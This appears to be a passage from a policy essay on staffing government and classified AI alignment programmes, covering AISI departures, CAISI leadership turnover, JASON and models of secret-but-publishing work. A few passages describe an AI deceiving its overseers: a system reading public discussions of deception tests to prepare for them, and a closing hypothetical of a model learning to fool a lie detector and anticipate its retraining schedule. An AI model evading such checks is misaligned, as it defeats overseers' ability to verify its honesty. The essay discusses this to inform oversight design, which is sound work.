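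Irving had reasons to be polite, since he was still advising AISI and trying to help it recruit. But he went much further than politeness required by encouraging his friends to apply for his old job, which he would hardly have done if he thought civil-service rules had ruined his research.

The founding post gives different reasons, because it explains why the group wanted a new organisation rather than why each person left AISI. The founders argued mainly for greater scale, with many more researchers, a wide range of theoretical approaches, and enough computing power for AI models to do much of the research.

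The founders also thought theorists from different schools needed to work together. Murfet's colleagues at Timaeus used learning theory to study when in training a developer can most easily change a model's behaviour, while AISI's theorists studied what behaviour the developer should reward. The founders expected each group to solve problems for the other, but thought that organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would have few chances to help each other before superintelligence arrived.

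The other argument is for independence from AI companies. If the researchers found that alignment was harder than people hoped, they wanted to be free to say so loudly. They also feared that inside a company they would drift towards the same urgent experimental work as everyone else.

The post compares Resolution with joining an AI company, but doesn't explain why the founders couldn't build such an organisation inside the British government. Money may be part of the reason. The guaranteed part of Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is worth about £81 million, three times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation. Few governments could give one research group that much money so quickly.

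Irving's family reasons can't explain why his colleagues left too. Resolution lets some researchers work from London, so his colleagues may not have had to move. They may have wanted to keep working with him, agreed with the argument about scale, or wanted better pay, although Resolution's lower remote salaries are close to AISI's. It isn't clear from the founding post which of these motives applied.

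The founders worried that AI companies might not share their most advanced models with a nonprofit unless it invested heavily in security, whereas AISI already had early access to several companies' models.

### What remains at AISI

The alignment team continued after the departures. The Alignment Project's August 2026 page still offered grant-holders the team's support, but it doesn't list the team's members, and the founding post doesn't give the number who stayed. The AI Security Institute also has a separate red team, which attacks systems to find their failures. In March 2026 the institute was recruiting researchers for the red team to study misalignment and develop tests for it, which is mostly experimental work.

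By then Hilton was hiring for another new team. UK AISI's spring 2026 job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, describes a team that would study how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. The team would use expertise available only within government, especially from the national security community. It might find it harder to publish than a team that writes proofs about debate.

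AISI still does alignment research, but it has lost its chief theorist and at least two of his colleagues. It has difficulty hiring senior researchers, so it may not replace Irving quickly.

### How the case bears on the objection

AISI's theorists published their agenda, their main protocol and many of their open problems, even though they were civil servants with a duty of confidentiality. Irving says that much of AISI's work with governments, by contrast, happens behind the scenes. A government can evidently keep some advice private and still let theorists at the same institute publish.

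The team's experience also counts against the premise about exchange with outsiders. The team discussed unfinished work with strangers, and academics from Berkeley and Austin corrected its main theorem and became co-authors. Its method depended on giving problems to people outside government. AISI's rules may have slowed this exchange, but they did not stop it.

The team's history can't show whether conceptual work needs open discussion, because the team never tried to work without it. The founding post gives some support to the view that open discussion is unnecessary. According to the post, science advances fastest when a few very talented people with the right mix of skills share a building and talk regularly. A secret laboratory could provide that, as Los Alamos did. But Resolution still plans to publish quickly by default, so its founders don't seem to think discussion among colleagues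 is enough.

The evidence on recruitment is mixed. AISI attracted a leading theorist from DeepMind, and he brought in or worked with others who knew the field well. But AISI had light vetting, few limits on nationality and an allowance that roughly doubled some salaries. An agency that kept the ordinary rules might have done worse. People who decided not to apply because of the pay or the vetting form don't usually write about it, so public accounts probably make recruitment look easier than it was.

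AISI was less successful at keeping its theorists. Two years is a short time in a field where finding a good definition can take that long. A small team that depends on one senior person can lose much of its ability to do theory when that person moves away. The four premises don't cover retention, and removing secrecy wouldn't solve it.

Government work also took Irving away from theory by broadening the range of questions he advised on. When he started, he spent about 80 percent of his advisory time on safety cases. By the end, 80 percent went on a broad range of research and policy questions, and only 20 percent on alignment. He enjoyed this and thought it was valuable, and a minister who needs advice about AI will naturally want to ask the best person available. A government that wanted such a person to produce theory would have to protect some of their time for it.

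A classified programme would differ from AISI in how much freedom managers could give researchers, as well as in its level of vetting. AISI's managers let the team publish, and Irving's account suggests that the team's success helped it win more freedom. A manager in a classified programme couldn't let a theorist answer a stranger's comment just because the team had earned his trust. The halt to CAISI's publications in Washington suggests that even an unclassified institute can quickly lose the freedom to publish.

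AISI's theorists also gave officials little reason to intervene, because a debate protocol or a list of open problems is of little use to a hostile government. A dual-use result, like the training method in the hypothetical American draft, would have been a much harder test of AISI's openness.

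## Would leading researchers accept such posts?

Some leading alignment researchers have accepted jobs at unclassified government institutes. It is much harder to tell whether they would join a classified programme, because no such programme has publicly tried to recruit them.

### Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and founded ARC, went to work for the US government in 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

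The job involved little theory. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes it as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, especially for capabilities that concern national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks. A government can evidently recruit a leading theorist, but Christiano, like Irving in London, took a post that moved him away from theory.

Before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, whom VentureBeat didn't identify as NIST employees. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called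 Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as assessing chemical and biological risks. But he sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers.

Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, and no wave of resignations became public. But a theorist might have a harder time with such colleagues than he did, because her work could be about systems nobody has built yet.

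Christiano stayed on when the Trump administration took over. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense and said he was also joining the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation, a more direct source, called him a current senior adviser at CAISI and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. At CAISI, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He therefore keeps a government role but can no longer do the testing that Raimondo hired him for.

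Christiano has also shown that a researcher can work for an open institute and stay visible in public discussion. *Paul Christiano*, his profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, gives CAISI as his affiliation and points readers to his alignment writing. A theorist in a classified programme would probably find it much harder to stay visible.

### Four days as director

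CAISI's directors have had less secure jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute under President Biden, announced her departure in February 2025, while Fortune (2025) was reporting fears of layoffs there. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He is best known for experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

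Burns lasted four days in the job, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court, after the company had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

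*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a gentler account from a Commerce Department official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the department chose his replacement while he was still being onboarded. The accounts disagree about whether he had started, but either way he lost the job before he could do much in it.

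None of these reports mentions any doubt about his competence or any problem with his vetting. If the Post was right, the White House objected to his former employer. That could affect much of the field, because many senior alignment researchers have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the government rejects people from any company it is quarrelling with, it will have even fewer candidates, and researchers can't know in advance which company that will be.

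Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, three weeks into his own job, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by November. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

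The centre's place in the government was also changing. In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and to Cairncross, who had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

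### What turnover does to the value of a post

A researcher deciding whether to take an offer has to consider how long the job will last as well as how good it is. Suppose a theorist expects a productive year in government to be worth one and a half years in her present job, but would need six months to get started and another six to resettle after she leaves.

If she stays for four years, she gets three and a half productive years, worth 5.25 ordinary ones. The whole episode takes four and a half years, so she gains three-quarters of a year's work. If she loses the post after six months, just as she is ready to begin, she has wasted a full year. With these invented numbers, she should accept only if she has more than a 57 percent chance of staying for the four years.

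Turnover at the top can also hurt researchers who keep their jobs, because a new director may have different priorities. Conceptual work is especially vulnerable because it can take a long time to show results. If a theorist needs two years to find a definition, and there is a 10 percent chance each year that politics will interrupt her work, she has an 81 percent chance of getting two undisturbed years. If the yearly risk is 50 percent, her chance falls to 25 percent.

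A researcher is less exposed to turnover than a director, though. Christiano has outlasted at least three directors. Turnover may also matter less to someone who wants to influence policy, because that sometimes takes only a week.

### What a government can offer

The best-documented attraction of these posts is influence. In his first few days at UK AISI, Irving helped word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at an international summit in 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he had often seen technical research affect important government decisions, and that very senior officials wanted to understand AI. Few university theorists get such opportunities. But someone who accepts a post for this reason will probably want to spend her time advising officials, so influence appeals most to people who are willing to do less theory.

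Governments can also offer access to models that the public can't use. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the companies cooperate voluntarily, according to The Next Web. A theorist who moved to Washington for the models could lose access if a company stopped cooperating, or if a conflict of interest forced her to recuse herself, as Christiano did.

Access matters less to theorists than to experimenters. Irving thinks research that needs a model's full internal workings or very large training runs is usually easiest inside an AI company anyway. A theorist might still want an unreleased model as an assistant, especially if it was much better than public ones, or to check whether her assumptions fit systems companies were about to release.

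But if a theorist with this access gets an important idea from a secret model's behaviour, she may not be able to explain publicly where it came from. The more she depends on restricted models, the harder it becomes to keep her theory public.

A rich government could also pay for engineers, computing power and a large theory group, but might not choose to. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Resolution's grant guarantees it more than ten times that amount, although over a longer period.

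### The argument over AICRAFT

In early 2026 the company AE Studio offered alignment researchers engineering help paid for by DARPA. Its scheme, AICRAFT, would select six researchers with risky ideas that nobody else was likely to test. Each would receive $1,000 and spend about two hours a week for two weeks directing a team of engineers. The most promising project might then continue for three months.

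AE Studio argued that the United States has far more machine-learning engineers than alignment experts, so the experts should spend as little time as possible on coding and management. It added that the armed forces have a strong reason to pay for alignment, because they can't rely on a system that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. It hoped that a successful trial would lead to much more government funding.

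When the company advertised the scheme on LessWrong, one reader objected to its being posted there. The reader, who strongly opposed war, thought that armies were the worst possible users of advanced AI because they build dangerous systems on purpose, and that making such a system obey its commanders wouldn't make it safe for anyone else. The reader wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles of their own, including respect for peace and the law, and saw recent American military action as another reason to refuse.

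Defenders of the scheme replied that the Pentagon would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped, and that the systems would be less well aligned if the researchers refused. One defender added that telling a system to be good is a wish rather than a technical method. Another pointed out that AICRAFT was in the Pentagon's basic research category, so it resembled an ordinary science grant more than a weapons contract.

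The reply is right that refusing won't stop the Pentagon, but it depends on the researcher's help mainly making the Pentagon's systems safer. Better alignment could also make commanders willing to use AI in operations where they otherwise wouldn't trust it. Whether that is good depends on the operations, which were the objector's concern. The opponents also meant different things by a safe system. A system that does exactly what a general intends is aligned in the sense used here, even if the general intends something terrible.

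Secrecy makes the moral objection stronger. If a DARPA-funded theorist publishes a way to detect deception, hospitals, foreign governments and the American armed forces can all use it, but if the Pentagon keeps it secret, she has helped only the military. Someone willing to do the published work could reasonably refuse to do the secret work. Another reader seems to have had a related concern, and asked who would own the results and what hurdles researchers would face before publishing.

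The dispute involved only a few people, and the objector conceded that most readers might disagree. The work in dispute also amounted to about four hours, a much smaller commitment than a classified job.

### Mathematicians after Snowden

Mathematicians had a larger version of this argument after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about mass surveillance by the NSA and GCHQ. The documents also strengthened suspicions that the NSA had promoted a random-number standard with a hidden weakness. Anyone who knew the secret could have predicted the numbers and read messages that depended on them. This upset mathematicians in particular, because it suggested the agency had used their subject to make everyone's communications less secure.

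Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago wrote to the American Mathematical Society's journal that the society should cut all ties with the NSA. He wanted working for the agency to become socially unacceptable, as working for the KGB was for many people in the Soviet Union. Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh argued in New Scientist in 2014 that mathematicians who disliked what the intelligence agencies were doing should refuse to cooperate with them.

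Other mathematicians defended the agencies' work against terrorists and hostile states. Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, admitted in the society's journal in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the suspect standard after outsiders found the possible weakness. But he denied that this proved a wider effort to undermine encryption.

The society didn't follow Beilinson's advice, and both agencies still employ many mathematicians. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many people turned down jobs because of the leaks. Even if thousands did, the agencies could have hired others, because universities produce new mathematicians every year. An alignment programme that lost a handful of candidates might not be able to replace them.

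The mathematicians' main complaint was about surveillance, which an alignment team needn't do. A theorist who refused to help GCHQ intercept messages might happily work on honest AI for UK AISI. But she would have to trust the government not to reassign her later or use her methods for something she opposed. She could check this more easily at an open institute than at a classified one. If the government placed the team in an intelligence agency, some people would refuse to join because of what the rest of the agency does.

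### Would limits on publication drive researchers away?

In an interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Helen Toner, who helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said she expected "at least some significant number" of AI researchers to work elsewhere if the American government restricted publication without their support. Americans might go to Canada or Britain, while people from China or Russia might return home.

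Her evidence was the reaction to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first released only a smaller version, explaining that it wanted to protect the public from misuse of the full model. Many researchers were outraged anyway, and Toner thought they would be even angrier if a government did something similar.

She compared them with computer-security researchers, who are used to secrecy and whose skills are obviously useful for attack and defence. Someone whose work might also improve healthcare, energy and education has more reason to dislike working in "a windowless basement" at the NSA. By that reasoning, alignment theorists should be hard to recruit for secret work, because they usually want every developer to use their results.

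Toner was talking about AI research in general, and since 2019 many researchers have accepted secrecy at private companies. In 2023 OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and it still had no trouble hiring. This suggests that limits on publishing don't always make researchers leave. But companies offered them shares, large amounts of computing power and a chance to build the most advanced models. A government imposing similar limits would have less to offer in return.

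*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* adapts her prediction to alignment, proposing that states keep their most capable systems secret but publish their alignment methods, partly because researchers prefer to publish and will go where they can. It notes that some methods also make models more capable and suggests removing the sensitive details. This policy would probably make a state programme more attractive to theorists, though those with dual-use results would still have to accept an official's decision about what to remove.

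A theorist who objected only to the publication rules could go to Resolution or a university. Emigration, which Toner imagined, wouldn't be necessary. These alternatives make it easier to refuse a classified post than it was for physicists in 1943, when Los Alamos had most of the interesting work in their field.

### Surveys of other people

There seems to be no published survey of alignment researchers' willingness to do government or classified work. The closest evidence is CSET's 2019 survey of 160 professionals with AI skills at American companies. CSET wanted to know whether employees who had recently protested against military contracts represented the industry. In 2018, for instance, more than 3,000 Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

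According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), 38 percent of survey respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects and nearly 40 percent were neutral. The rest, a little over a fifth, were negative or had no clear view. The title of the full report, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), combines one respondent's reason for accepting such work with another's reason for refusing it.

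The survey questions were about projects that the Pentagon funded through grants or contracts, so a respondent could agree to take part and still keep her employer and salary. She might answer differently if the offer included a polygraph, a duty to submit her writing for review and a move to a government laboratory. The respondents were also industry professionals, most of whom had probably never done conceptual alignment work.

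CSET later compared its results with those of a 2021 survey in which RAND, a research organisation, asked private-sector software engineers about possible military uses of AI. That survey didn't cover alignment theorists either. Because the field is so small, an agency could learn more by telling the 20 or 30 people it most wanted to hire exactly what the publication and vetting rules would be, and asking whether they would accept a post.

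Even then, it should treat their answers cautiously. People can condemn secret work in public but accept it when the problem is interesting enough, or approve of it in principle but find the vetting form unbearable. Researchers' past choices are better evidence, but they cover only jobs that governments have offered. So far they suggest that leading researchers will join open institutes, usually to do something other than theory. No leading alignment theorist is publicly known to have joined a classified alignment programme, but such an appointment might be secret.

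### How much would a few refusals matter?

A few refusals may harm a theoretical programme more than an engineering project, because the programme might depend on one person having the right idea. If three of the best 100 engineers turn down an engineering project, the managers can usually hire three slightly weaker ones and finish a little later.

Suppose there are ten leading theorists, each with an independent 5 percent chance per year of finding a crucial definition. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 40 percent. If three refuse to join the programme, it falls to 30 percent. Hiring 100 ordinary researchers, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year, would not quite make up for the loss, because it would raise the total to only 37 percent.

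These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the size of the gap in ability, which nobody has measured. If an ordinary recruit had a 0.5 percent chance, about 30 of them would make up for the three refusals. Success also depends on who talks to whom, which the calculation leaves out.

The calculation also counts anyone who refuses as lost, though she will probably continue her research somewhere else. If she finds the crucial definition at Resolution and publishes it, the government team can read it the same day. The programme does lose her opinion on its own secret results and systems. An open institute would lose little, since its staff could email her, but a classified programme would lose much more.

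A government might also recruit strong mathematicians from other fields. Nearly all of today's alignment theorists came from other fields; Christiano's doctorate, for example, was in statistical learning theory. Newcomers and outsiders can contribute quickly, as Cocks did at GCHQ and as the academics who repaired the prover-estimator theorem did. UK AISI built its grant programme on the same idea.

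In each of these cases, though, somebody had already turned a vague worry into a precise question. An excellent mathematician who knew nothing about alignment might solve the problem she was given but miss what Barnes noticed, that it was narrower than the one that mattered. She could learn to notice such things, but that might take years, as it did for Irving with obfuscated arguments.

A programme could therefore replace many of the researchers who refuse, but it would need at least a few people who can choose the problems. Their refusal would do the most damage at the beginning, when the newcomers would have nobody else to learn from. The best newcomers might later be able to choose the problems themselves.

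The most practical source of newcomers for a classified programme may be the mathematicians who already work for the NSA and GCHQ. They have clearances and have already accepted working in secret. They are also used to looking for flaws in systems designed to deceive them. But they would still need to learn the field from an alignment theorist who could get a clearance and was willing to take the job.

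## Which ways of organising the work avoid the obstacles, and what do they cost?

No arrangement avoids every obstacle. For theory, the best compromise is probably an open institute where a few members have clearances and the rest can talk to anyone. It would protect dual-use results less well than a secret programme, and a government could stop it from publishing at any time.

The table compares six arrangements, using American rules except where it mentions Britain.

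| Arrangement | Exchange with outsiders | Nationality | Pay | Dual-use results | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open institute with a few cleared members | Free for most staff while managers allow it | Flexible in Britain, mostly citizens in America | Government rates | Managers can withhold them | Some, if companies agree |
| Grants to outside researchers | Free | Open to many countries | The host's rates | Weak protection | Rare |
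| Contractor-run laboratory or research centre | Free in open groups | Citizens only for secret work | The contractor's rates | Strong protection in secret groups | Good if it hosts the main project |
| Part-time cleared advisers | Ideas come in easily but rarely go out | Citizens only | Their usual salary, plus fees | Strong protection | Whatever the sponsor shows them |
| Secret programme that publishes alignment results | Good on published results | Citizens inside, anyone outside | Government or contractor rates | Depends on the editing | Full access for staff who need it |
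| Restricted discussion network | Good among members | Open to many countries, except for secret material | Members' existing salaries | Moderate protection | Whatever members' employers share |

### The case for secrecy

Some alignment findings also help people build stronger systems. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make systems follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

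Theory can have the same effect. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, the pseudonymous independent researcher porby (2022) gives the example of a proof about how much computation a certain type of network can do. Alignment researchers could use the proof, but so could a developer looking for the most powerful design. porby also suspects that some important alignment advances, such as stopping models from behaving strangely in unfamiliar situations, would make current systems much more capable.

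Officials who can't tell how dangerous a result is have a reason to delay publishing it, because they can't take it back afterwards. Publishing an incomplete alignment method could also do harm if a company mistook it for a full solution and built a system it couldn't control.

AI systems may read the research too. A commenter on porby's post pointed out that developers might train a future system on the whole internet, including discussions of tests meant to detect deception. A deceptive system could use those discussions to prepare for the tests. porby agreed that keeping such material out of training data was easy and worthwhile, but didn't want to make research much harder to share for that reason.

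A theorist without access to secret systems may also study the wrong problem. Suppose she spends two years developing a way to detect deception in the reasoning that models write out in English. Meanwhile, a secret project switches to a model that reasons in long strings of numbers nobody can read, and its staff aren't allowed to tell her. Her proofs may be correct but useless to that project.

These are good reasons to hold back particular papers and to show some theorists the real systems. A government could do both and still publish most of its theoretical research.

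### An open institute with a few cleared members

In one arrangement, most theorists work in an ordinary office and publish their results. Two or three colleagues with clearances read a secret project's results and turn the problems they find into questions the others can work on in public. UK AISI is a rough example, since its theorists published freely while other staff worked with the national security community.

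The cleared members would have a difficult job. One who knew about the model with unreadable reasoning couldn't tell her colleague that his work on reasoning in English had become less useful. She could suggest that the team study several kinds of reasoning, including unreadable ones, but if she kept pushing for the unreadable kind, people might guess why. She would also have to be careful about what she posted on the Alignment Forum.

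That makes it hard to choose whom to clear. The institute would want to clear someone who is good at recognising which problems matter, but losing that person would harm the public discussion most.

At a government institute, managers can withhold a dual-use result without classifying it, and cleared staff can handle any result that needs classifying. But managers can also suppress harmless work, as happened to CAISI's staff. An American institute would also face the pay ceiling and the limits on hiring foreigners.

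### Grants to outside researchers

Grants such as those from UK AISI's Alignment Project avoid most of the personal obstacles, because researchers keep their existing jobs and can discuss their work with anyone.

Grants are the weakest arrangement for keeping sensitive discoveries secret. A grant-funded mathematician who accidentally discovers a much cheaper way to train models may explain it to her students before she realises what it is. She will also usually have access only to public models, so she is more likely than a government theorist to study an outdated problem. The funder's staff can steer her towards better questions, but only as far as their own secrecy rules allow.

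Grants may also become less open to foreigners. According to an announcement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *United States*, the Pentagon agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on several research programmes, including $40 million for AI Forge. A senior official promised to protect taxpayer-funded research "from foreign exploitation". Depending on the rules that follow, an American grant-holder might find it harder to work with a colleague in Shanghai, even on a paper they both intend to publish.

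### National laboratories and research centres

A government can also own a laboratory and pay someone else to run it, as the US government did at Los Alamos. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is a current example. Bennet (2026) reports in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that UChicago Argonne will keep running it under a new five-year contract starting in October 2026.

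Staff at such a laboratory work for the contractor, so the General Schedule doesn't limit their pay. Congress limits how much of each salary the government will reimburse, but to more than twice the General Schedule ceiling. A five-year contract also gives theorists some protection from the turnover that CAISI has had, although the department can still change what it pays the laboratory to study.

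Federally funded research and development centres are similar. An outside organisation runs each centre, which works for the government long term and can see information that ordinary contractors can't. RAND runs one, the National Defense Research Institute. The Pentagon gave it a $452.5 million order for research, modelling and wargames (Jamison, 2026, *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*).

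A laboratory can have open and secret groups on the same site. An uncleared theorist could publish her definitions while a cleared colleague tested them on a secret model. But managers might gradually move the theory into the secret part because it is more convenient to have everyone in one place. A ban on Chinese nationals at national laboratories, like the one Republican senators requested, would also affect the open groups.

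Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something like this for one part of a centralised American AGI project. She would put a team in a national laboratory, perhaps Sandia, to develop ways of checking whether countries obey a treaty limiting AI development. The team would work outside the core project with less strict clearances, because its technology is less sensitive than the models and researchers can develop it separately. This arrangement would also make it easier to work with foreign projects, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI.

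The same reasoning applies to much alignment theory, since people can, for example, work on a definition of deception without using the project's models. But in her plan, the alignment teams are part of the core project.

### JASON and part-time advice

JASON shows how academics can advise on secret work without giving up their public careers. It began around 1960, when physicists got Pentagon money to spend a summer studying the Defense Department's problems. The public radio station WAMC describes JASON's members as leading academics whose clearances "let them work on any problem". The Federation of American Scientists reported that the group reviewed research on AI and AGI for the Defense Department in January 2017.

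JASON's members used to meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, according to Physics Today's *Exploring JASON’s past, present, and future* (2011). A May 2026 government notice, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, describes JASON as a group of about 70 scholars. The government was looking for a contractor to organise at least four meetings a year, handle security and provide classified facilities.

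A six-week alignment programme could recruit American professors who would refuse a full-time government job. They would bring ideas from public research and see the secret systems for themselves, so they would be less likely to study the wrong problem. Six weeks is too short for most original conceptual work, but it may be long enough to find a serious flaw in someone else's work.

JASON also chooses its own members. In 2002, DARPA, which then oversaw the group, tried to decide who could join. JASON refused, and the dispute ended when the nonprofit MITRE Corporation took over its management, according to Physics World. Alignment theorists might want the same independence, since the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI for having worked at Anthropic.

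Part-time work also has drawbacks. JASON's incoming head told Nature in 2011 that attendance was the group's biggest challenge, because many members had other obligations. Members also get little public credit. POGO, a group that monitors the government, reported that only the chair and vice-chair openly acknowledged belonging to JASON. At the time, about 40 members were producing 12 to 15 reports a year.

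Most of those reports are classified or restricted, according to FAS, so outsiders learn little from them. Foreign theorists can't normally join because members need clearances. An American member might also have to submit some of her own papers for review throughout the year in return for a few weeks of access.

JASON has also depended heavily on its sponsors. Defense News (2019) reported that the Pentagon had ended its open-ended contract with the group that year and planned to commission studies one at a time. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons then gave the group an eight-month contract. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep using JASON, but the Pentagon requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million. MITRE's latest contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026, and the May notice was part of the search for a successor.

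### A secret programme that publishes its alignment work

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that a state keep its most capable systems secret but release its alignment code and training procedures, tests that anyone can run, and the results of attempts to make its systems misbehave. The state could deploy a system only after outsiders had reproduced the alignment results, and it would have to disclose any alignment failures.

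The essay gives the example of the United States finding a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, other countries continue with less safe ones, and any of them could lose control of a powerful system. If it publishes the method, everyone becomes safer and the United States keeps its lead, because a deception detector doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The essay compares this to giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes, but doesn't explain where those numbers come from.

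Its claim that publication "costs nothing strategically" is too strong, because an army that trusts its AI systems can use them more widely.

The essay treats tests, monitoring systems and tools for understanding how a model works as mostly safe to publish. For methods that also make systems more capable, it recommends leaving out the sensitive details, even if that makes the results harder to reproduce. If those details can't be left out, it recommends accepting a small loss of lead rather than keeping the method secret.

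An editor could publish the general finding about training order from the hypothetical forty-page draft, along with a way to test a model's goals, but leave out the particular order that saves so much computing. That would work only if the proof didn't need the missing order. Otherwise, readers couldn't check the result, and the author would lose the criticism she wanted.

A security official would probably keep that proof secret, but the essay's rule favours publishing it. The essay therefore proposes giving the decision to an independent body like NIST, with technical expertise, published criteria and public oversight. It also proposes international inspections like those for nuclear material.

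The proposal for a new body predicts that government agencies will resist publishing, so elected politicians would have to force them to do so before national security exemptions became routine. CAISI is part of NIST, but the White House could still stop CAISI from publishing, so the new body would need legal powers that CAISI lacks.

Hastings-Woodhouse would instead address the lack of outside critics by bringing some into the project. She recommends a civilian board of experts on catastrophic AI risk, perhaps from METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI or CAISI. Congress would give the board the power to approve or block the training of the largest models and their use inside the project. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors working there.

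Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board. They could continue only if a supermajority agreed. She admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so her plan would probably lead to pauses.

Several other features would help a theorist who thought the project was making a mistake:

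- An audit team would look for ways the alignment methods could fail. It might have its own inspector general, whose reports could be public with the sensitive parts removed.
- A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people responsible for reducing the risk weren't judging their own success.
- An employee could take a technical disagreement to a three-person panel outside her chain of command. Someone else could present her case so that she stayed anonymous.
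- Junior technical staff could stop a training run at once if they feared an extreme danger, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to measure how hard alignment is turning out to be and to stop if it isn't on track. She would put a hard limit on how much AI researchers speed up development, because making it 30 times faster might mean people need 30 times as many hours to review the work.

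These features would give a secret theorist more critics, some with real power, but the project would have to choose and clear them in advance. The three academics who corrected the prover-estimator theorem could do so because it was public. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't recommend publishing alignment results, but a government could add publication to her plan, so that the board scrutinises the secret models and the public checks the proofs.

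### A private network for vetted researchers

A restricted network would let researchers discuss dual-use results without publishing them or joining a secret programme. porby proposed one in 2022 for people in three situations. An independent researcher might discover a training trick that improved both safety and capability, and know nobody she could trust with it. Another might want to ask, without drawing attention to a sensitive topic, whether anyone had already studied it. Someone at a company might have an alignment result that her employer didn't want to use but wouldn't release, in case it revealed future products.

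Anyone could send a question, paper or dataset to the network, but people would need permission to read what others had sent. Only a handful of people could see the most sensitive material. Contracts would require members to keep secrets, and the network could hide a company's results from its competitors. porby thought ordinary security would be enough, because a rival would find it easier to hire a senior researcher for a lot of money than to steal the files.

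Such a network could give a theorist many of the critics she would find on the Forum, including foreigners. But if it accepted classified information, everyone who read that information would need a clearance. Sharing unpublished technology with foreign members could also break export-control rules, which are looser for open research. A private network may therefore be more useful than a government-run one for dual-use results that nobody has classified.

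The harder problem is getting people to use it. porby asked about a dozen people in the field, who thought the idea might be useful if it became popular but didn't say it solved a problem they had. Nobody was keen to coordinate it. Someone trustworthy would have to read the submissions and tell the right people about them, and anyone qualified probably had research to do instead. porby also expected large organisations to share little through it that they wouldn't publish anyway.

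A commenter thought porby had given up too easily. The commenter argued that the researchers were describing their own needs, when the problem was how the whole field coordinated. A single shared space where every member could read everything would take organisers much less work. It might attract more users, but one careless or dishonest member could leak everything.

A government could pay the coordinators, which would solve part of porby's problem. Companies might still hesitate to share their secrets with a network that the government funds and could later take over.

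### A flaw found from outside

Suppose a secret American project trains a model with a lie detector. When the detector flags an answer as dishonest, the training makes similar answers less likely. The model could learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest, so the project retrains the detector every 500 steps.

Maya, an imaginary theorist in Toronto, proves that a model will learn to fool this kind of detector if developers retrain the detector less than once every 100 steps. The project would respond by retraining it every 50 steps. That would also fail, because a model could learn to anticipate the regular schedule. Maya would notice this problem if she saw the plan.

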